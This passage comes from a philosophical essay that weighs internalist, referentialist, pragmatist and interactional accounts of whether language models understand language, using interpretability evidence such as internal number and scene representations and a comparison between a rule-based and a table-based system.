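Internalists would gain the most from a finished case. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued that a model's words can have meaning because of how its internal states relate to one another. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes their remark that many meaningful terms have "no discernible referent at all". "Unicorn" is an example. If these relations are enough for meaning, it doesn't matter that the model has never seen a man. Its state for one man waving has the right content if it leads the model to answer "one" when asked how many men are waving, and to reject the claim that nobody moved. A finished case would show that the same state has both effects.

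Søgaard gives a reason to expect such states. Real models can store only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to work out the rest. To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a model needs something that relates cars to vehicles. Søgaard calls a broad network of such relations a world model, and says a language model that has one has "inferential semantics", a grasp of how expressions relate to each other.

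By this standard, the number state alone would count for very little. Søgaard points out that nobody would call two word pairs an English-German dictionary, and a world model likewise has to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts. He admits there is no principled cut-off. The scene state would count for more if it worked for scenes in general, not just for people waving.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a finer scale. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers:

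- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features as facts connect things, for example the bridge with San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
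- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

The number state would reach the conceptual tier because it treats "man", "child" and "mouse" as alike in one respect. The scene state belongs to the second tier. The agreement mechanism as a whole is a candidate for the third, since one rule replaces thousands of noun-verb pairings. Beckmann and Queloz take "grokking" as a sign that training can produce such mechanisms. In grokking, a model apparently just memorises its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to succeed on new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time.

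They also warn that a model runs many mechanisms in parallel, with crude heuristics surviving alongside the compact mechanisms. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask where language models as a class belong on the scale, rather than which mechanism handles a given task. This limits what even a finished case proves. A model could use its number state for "The men near the car wave" and a memorised word pair for "The men wave". An internalist who found the number state should credit the model with understanding agreement only where the model uses that state.

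If researchers instead found that the model picked every verb from a long list, an internalist would have to conclude that it doesn't understand agreement, however well it writes. A search that found no representation of agreement would be much weaker evidence against understanding, because the representation might exist in a form that the tools miss.

The most serious objection to internalism is that structure doesn't determine what a state is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make this objection using the word "and", which should be the most favorable case for internalism. Someone who means conjunction by "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of A and B from "A and B". Even if a model follows these rules perfectly, so does an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its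 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, or just as well for on and off or bright and dim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express propositions, and they deny that anything in a language model does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that structure is not enough in general, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between a system's states and a set of things in the world. They make an exception for logical words, whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

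The objection has little force against the number state, since grammatical number is a property of the text the model receives, but it is much stronger against the scene state. The relations between the model's states don't determine whether one of them stands for a man waving or for a position in an elaborate game with the same structure. An internalist can reply that understanding doesn't require such a link to the world, but then has to accept that a system could understand a sentence about a man without having thoughts about men.

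### Referentialism

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) illustrates the referentialist's worry with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no idea how to answer, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

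A model trained on a lot of text about bears might give good advice, so the octopus's failure is no longer the most persuasive part of the story. The referentialist can still ask what connects the word "bear" in the model's answer to bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace this question to Stevan Harnad's 1990 example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. They call the version for language models the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols.

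Their answer is more optimistic than Bender and Koller's. They argue that a state refers to something in the world if it has the kind of causal and historical relations to it that Shea's theory of content requires.

A language model is causally connected to men and bears through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think the connection has to be direct for the model's representations to be about them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. A model would also learn its words from others.

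They also deny that giving a model cameras or a body would settle the matter. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the recordings. Its states for words would be richly connected to its states for sights and movements, but it would still have learned only from recordings. Connecting one internal state to another doesn't explain how either refers to anything outside the network.

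On this account, a finished case would supply much of what referentialists need. Interventions show that the model uses the information in its scene state, and copies of the model saved during training can show that the state arose because it carried that information. A researcher could also test whether the state stands for the scene or only for the words that describe it. For example, the narrator of a detective story might insist that one man entered the house while the clues show that two did. The state should match the clues if it represents the events, or the narrator's claim if it only records what the text asserts.

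But this test covers only what happens within the story. No experiment on activations can establish that a chain of testimony leads back to real men. That requires evidence about where the training text came from and what training rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is strongest for models that developers have fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers. Such training might help because raters prefer true answers to false ones, at least when they can tell the difference. Their ratings can therefore favour states that track the world as well as states that predict text.

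Søgaard objects that this makes reference depend on history in an absurd way. Suppose a model is already so good that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. The fine-tuned model would then refer to things, while an identical copy that was not fine-tuned would not. This counts against the view, but some theorists of function already accept similar results. They hold that a perfect duplicate of a person, formed by accident a moment ago, would have no beliefs because none of its states would have acquired a function. Søgaard thinks that models can refer both through their world models, which suit words for colours, and through chains of communication, which suit proper names.

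Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can refer. They leave open whether the model understands anything, and consider reference unlikely to be enough for understanding. The referentialists described in the first section also require the system to be in a position to know what would make a sentence true, so researchers would have to show that the model can use its scene state to judge whether a sentence fits a situation it has not encountered before.

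### Do the outputs mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even this modest claim about the model's words. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, though her words would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what she said. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could mean something different in another possible language.

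These intentions need not be conscious or elaborate. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if her concept of the mammal, and not her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she says "bat". This is a claim about which internal state causes an output, so researchers can test a very similar claim about a language model. When the model answers a question about flying mammals with "bat", they could replace its state for the animal with its state for the equipment and see whether it goes on to describe wood instead of wings.

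Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have such states, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The model does start with the same vector, but its layers then revise it using the surrounding words. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite evidence that the resulting representations are sensitive to context. A finished case would refute this part of the argument.

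It would not refute their claim that training on text can only produce beliefs about which tokens follow which. To support this claim, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same, a model would learn the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But this argument holds the statistics fixed, and meaning could only affect the model through them. If "bat" meant "teacup", people would write different sentences with it, and the statistics would change. By the same reasoning, a thermometer would not be sensitive to temperature, because it would give the same reading if something else had expanded its mercury by the same amount. The example does show that the statistics might fit more than one set of meanings, which is the same problem the internalist faces.

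Other philosophers think reference requires much less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye do. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, someone reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She has said something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model picks up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the borrower must at least intend to use the name as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

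A failed search for internal representations would affect referentialists differently. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the model would lack the states that are supposed to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen's view would be almost unaffected, since they hold that a name's history mostly determines what it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect the search to fail. They think readers supply the apparent meaning of a model's output, as readers would if an ant's trail happened to form an English sentence.

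### Pragmatism

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by answers to questions. They start with a subject, which they call the scope, and specify the questions that belong to it and how likely each one is to come up. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the subject if

average score ≥ PG and probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

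PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number, such as 0.001. The answer "I don't know" can score well or badly, depending on the question.

They defend this as a definition, not just a test, citing the pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing is only our conception of its practical effects. On this view, if two systems answer equally well, there is no further fact about which one really understands, and examining their internal states adds nothing. They consider internalism and referentialism too poorly defined to apply rigorously.

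A finished case would greatly weaken that last complaint, because the case would consist of definite criteria and experiments that could have failed. But it would not change Leyton-Brown and Shoham's verdict on the model. By their standard, a model that answered poorly would fail to understand even if the case were finished, and one that answered excellently would succeed even if nobody could find any representations in it. A pragmatist still needs a much wider set of questions, because agreement and simple scenes are a very small part of English.

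Pragmatism avoids disputes about hidden states, but people can still dispute which mistakes matter, and the verdict depends heavily on how one scores the answers. Yao and colleagues' figure for pythia-1b at the end of training was 94.8%, far above a passing grade of 0.7. But if every wrong verb counts as ridiculous, the model fails by a wide margin, because it makes mistakes about 5% of the time and the limit is 0.1%. If "The man with the children wave" gets 0.2 instead of 0, the model passes easily.

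van Dijk and colleagues defend a gentler pragmatism. They point out that we never observe other people's mental states. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we attribute a desire to catch the bus because this explains the running and lets us predict that the person will wave at the driver. Attributing understanding to a language model is justified if it is similarly useful. Scientists may reasonably be more reluctant than ordinary users, because they also want their descriptions to fit other accepted theories. van Dijk and colleagues have no objection in principle to studying which activations go with which mental states, and a finished case could help to persuade scientists that such descriptions are worth using. It would still not reveal whether the understanding was "real", a question they think critics of language models have never made clear.

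Some philosophers who explain meaning through use would ask for more than correct answers. They distinguish responding to a norm from treating it as binding. A parrot whose trainer rewards it for saying "waves" responds to a norm of English. A speaker who says "wave", notices the mistake and corrects it seems to do more. A researcher could look for a state in the model that registers its errors and leads it to correct them. Finding one would be relevant evidence, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that treating a norm as binding means being answerable to other people for breaking it.

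### Meaning made between people

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that people create meaning as they act together. In their view, meaning doesn't exist ready-made in anyone's head or in a model's activations, so looking inside a model misses where meaning arises. They discuss explaining a model's answers to its users and don't address whether models understand language, but their argument applies to that question too.

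One of their examples is a clinic where patients take numbered tickets. The screen starts calling numbers out of order, and an AI assistant displays its reasons, such as "higher risk". The patients keep arguing and the queue breaks up. A clerk then tells everyone that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies and that the normal order will resume with number 10. People sit down again. The list of internal reasons did not restore the queue, because a queue exists only while people share an understanding of what to do next.

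Pafla and colleagues also suspect that the concepts researchers find inside models are ones the researchers put there themselves. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers grouped features by hand and named the groups. The warning is fair, but tests can show that a researcher's concepts fit a model poorly. "Black" and "white" turned out to describe Othello-GPT's board state less well than "mine" and "yours". A finished case has, by definition, survived such tests.

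The claim about interaction is harder to answer with experiments on activations. The number on a patient's ticket means what it does because of what everyone in the room expects, and no state inside one participant contains all those expectations. But a participant who couldn't track which number came next could do little to keep the queue going. Examining a system's internals can explain how it takes part, even if what each participant means also depends on the others. The argument therefore shows that an internal case is incomplete without showing that it is irrelevant.

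A finished case would also show what changes a model's output, which is something Pafla and colleagues ask for. They contrast a chatbot's vague explanations with a simple scoring rule for patients with chest pain, in which an elevated result on one blood test always adds one point. Staff can see exactly what would change the decision. Researchers gain the same kind of control when they know that a change to the number state always changes the verb, but clinic staff don't benefit unless someone builds that knowledge into the tool they use.

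### Two systems with the same record

The main disagreement between internalists and pragmatists is easiest to see in two systems that have given the same answers so far. Both have chosen the verb after the same 100 sentence openings, drawn at random from English text, without a mistake. One stores the subject's number in a variable and uses it to choose the verb. The other looks up each combination of subject and verb in a table. The table covers 98% of the openings people write, and the system guesses on the rest, so it will be wrong 1% of the time. It had a 37% chance of getting all 100 right.

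An internalist who looks inside the two systems can immediately tell them apart, using the same interventions that distinguish one rule from 4,000 entries. Referentialists have less reason to care about the difference, because neither system needs any connection to the world to choose a verb.

A pragmatist need not treat the two systems alike, because Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition concerns the whole scope, not only the questions someone has asked. If wrong verbs count as ridiculous answers and the limit on such answers is 0.1%, the system with the table already fails the definition, though nobody has seen it fail. The system with the variable passes, provided that it reads grammatical number correctly from new nouns. Pragmatists are interested in dispositions, which cover sentences nobody has tried, and what happens inside a system can be evidence about how it would handle them.

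Leyton-Brown and Shoham come close to this conclusion. They let a system supply a procedure, such as a piece of code, along with an answer, and give it credit for every question to which the procedure applies. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a system without a procedure gives no ridiculous answers to 10,000 random questions, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of ridiculous answers is at most 0.03%. If a reliable procedure handles 90% of the scope, the system only has to give no ridiculous answers to 1,000 random questions from the remaining tenth, because that limits the rate there to 0.3%, or 0.03% overall.

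The saving assumes that the system actually used the procedure it supplied and would use it reliably on all the other questions. A model's own account of its reasoning is poor evidence for either assumption, and interventions on a number variable, repeated on new nouns and constructions, are much better. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's mathematics therefore gives a pragmatist a reason to look inside the model, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves.

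### Do the views converge?

Internalists and pragmatists agree on a good deal in practice. Both should want to know whether the number variable works for new nouns, and both should trust the system with the table less on unusual sentences. A pragmatist can also use an internalist's experiments to choose which sentences to try next.

The pragmatist has a good reply to anyone who takes this as a victory for internalism. Worn brake pads are evidence that a car will stop badly, but having good brakes consists in stopping well, whatever the brakes look like inside. Internal evidence is also unnecessary. The system with the table has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000 random openings without an error, so a larger sample would almost certainly expose it without anyone looking inside. A random sample also includes sentences that some other mechanism handles. Beckmann and Queloz's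 warning suggests that a study of the number variable could miss these.

For grammatical agreement this reply is convincing, because a program can mark thousands of answers for almost nothing. It is less convincing when people have to mark the answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that this would cost six figures at $10 an answer, and developers would have to pay again whenever they retrain the model. Internal evidence would therefore be most useful for open-ended questions, where interpretability has made the least progress. Random sampling also doesn't help with kinds of sentence that are missing from the sample, such as sentences about next year's inventions.

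Some disagreement would remain even if we could test without limit. In the small language with 50 nouns and 40 verbs, a table can be complete, and then the two systems would always give the same answers. An internalist would still deny that the system with the table understands agreement, while a pragmatist would see no real difference between the two. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that natural subjects are never that small. That is true of English, but many of the tasks interpretability researchers study are that small.

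The opposite case is a model whose number variable works but whose fine-tuning makes it write the wrong verb form every time. An internalist would say that the model understands agreement but doesn't show it. A pragmatist would say that it has lost the ability, perhaps only temporarily if a little retraining would restore it. They would make all the same predictions about the model but disagree about whether it understands agreement.

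The table gives the verdict of each view, with referentialism divided according to what its defenders think reference requires.

| View | What a finished case adds | What a failure takes away | What is still missing | The two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Direct evidence of understanding, for the tasks that the mechanism handles | The claim to understand, if the model uses only a table; little, if the search finds nothing | Coverage of most concepts, and an answer to the AND gate | Only the one with the variable understands agreement |
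| Referentialism based on causes and history | Evidence that the model exploits a state that can be wrong | The states that were supposed to refer | A history that links the states to the world, and the ability to judge whether sentences are true | The difference matters little |
| Referentialism based on intentions | Evidence that one internal state, and not another, explains the choice of a word | Nothing, since its defenders expect failure | A reason to think the states concern more than tokens | Neither means anything by its words |
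| Pragmatism | Evidence about answers to new questions | Nothing, if the answers are good | Good answers over a much wider scope | They differ only if their answers to new questions would |
| Meaning in interaction | An account of how the model manages to take part | Little | Shared activity with people | Depends on how each does in real exchanges |
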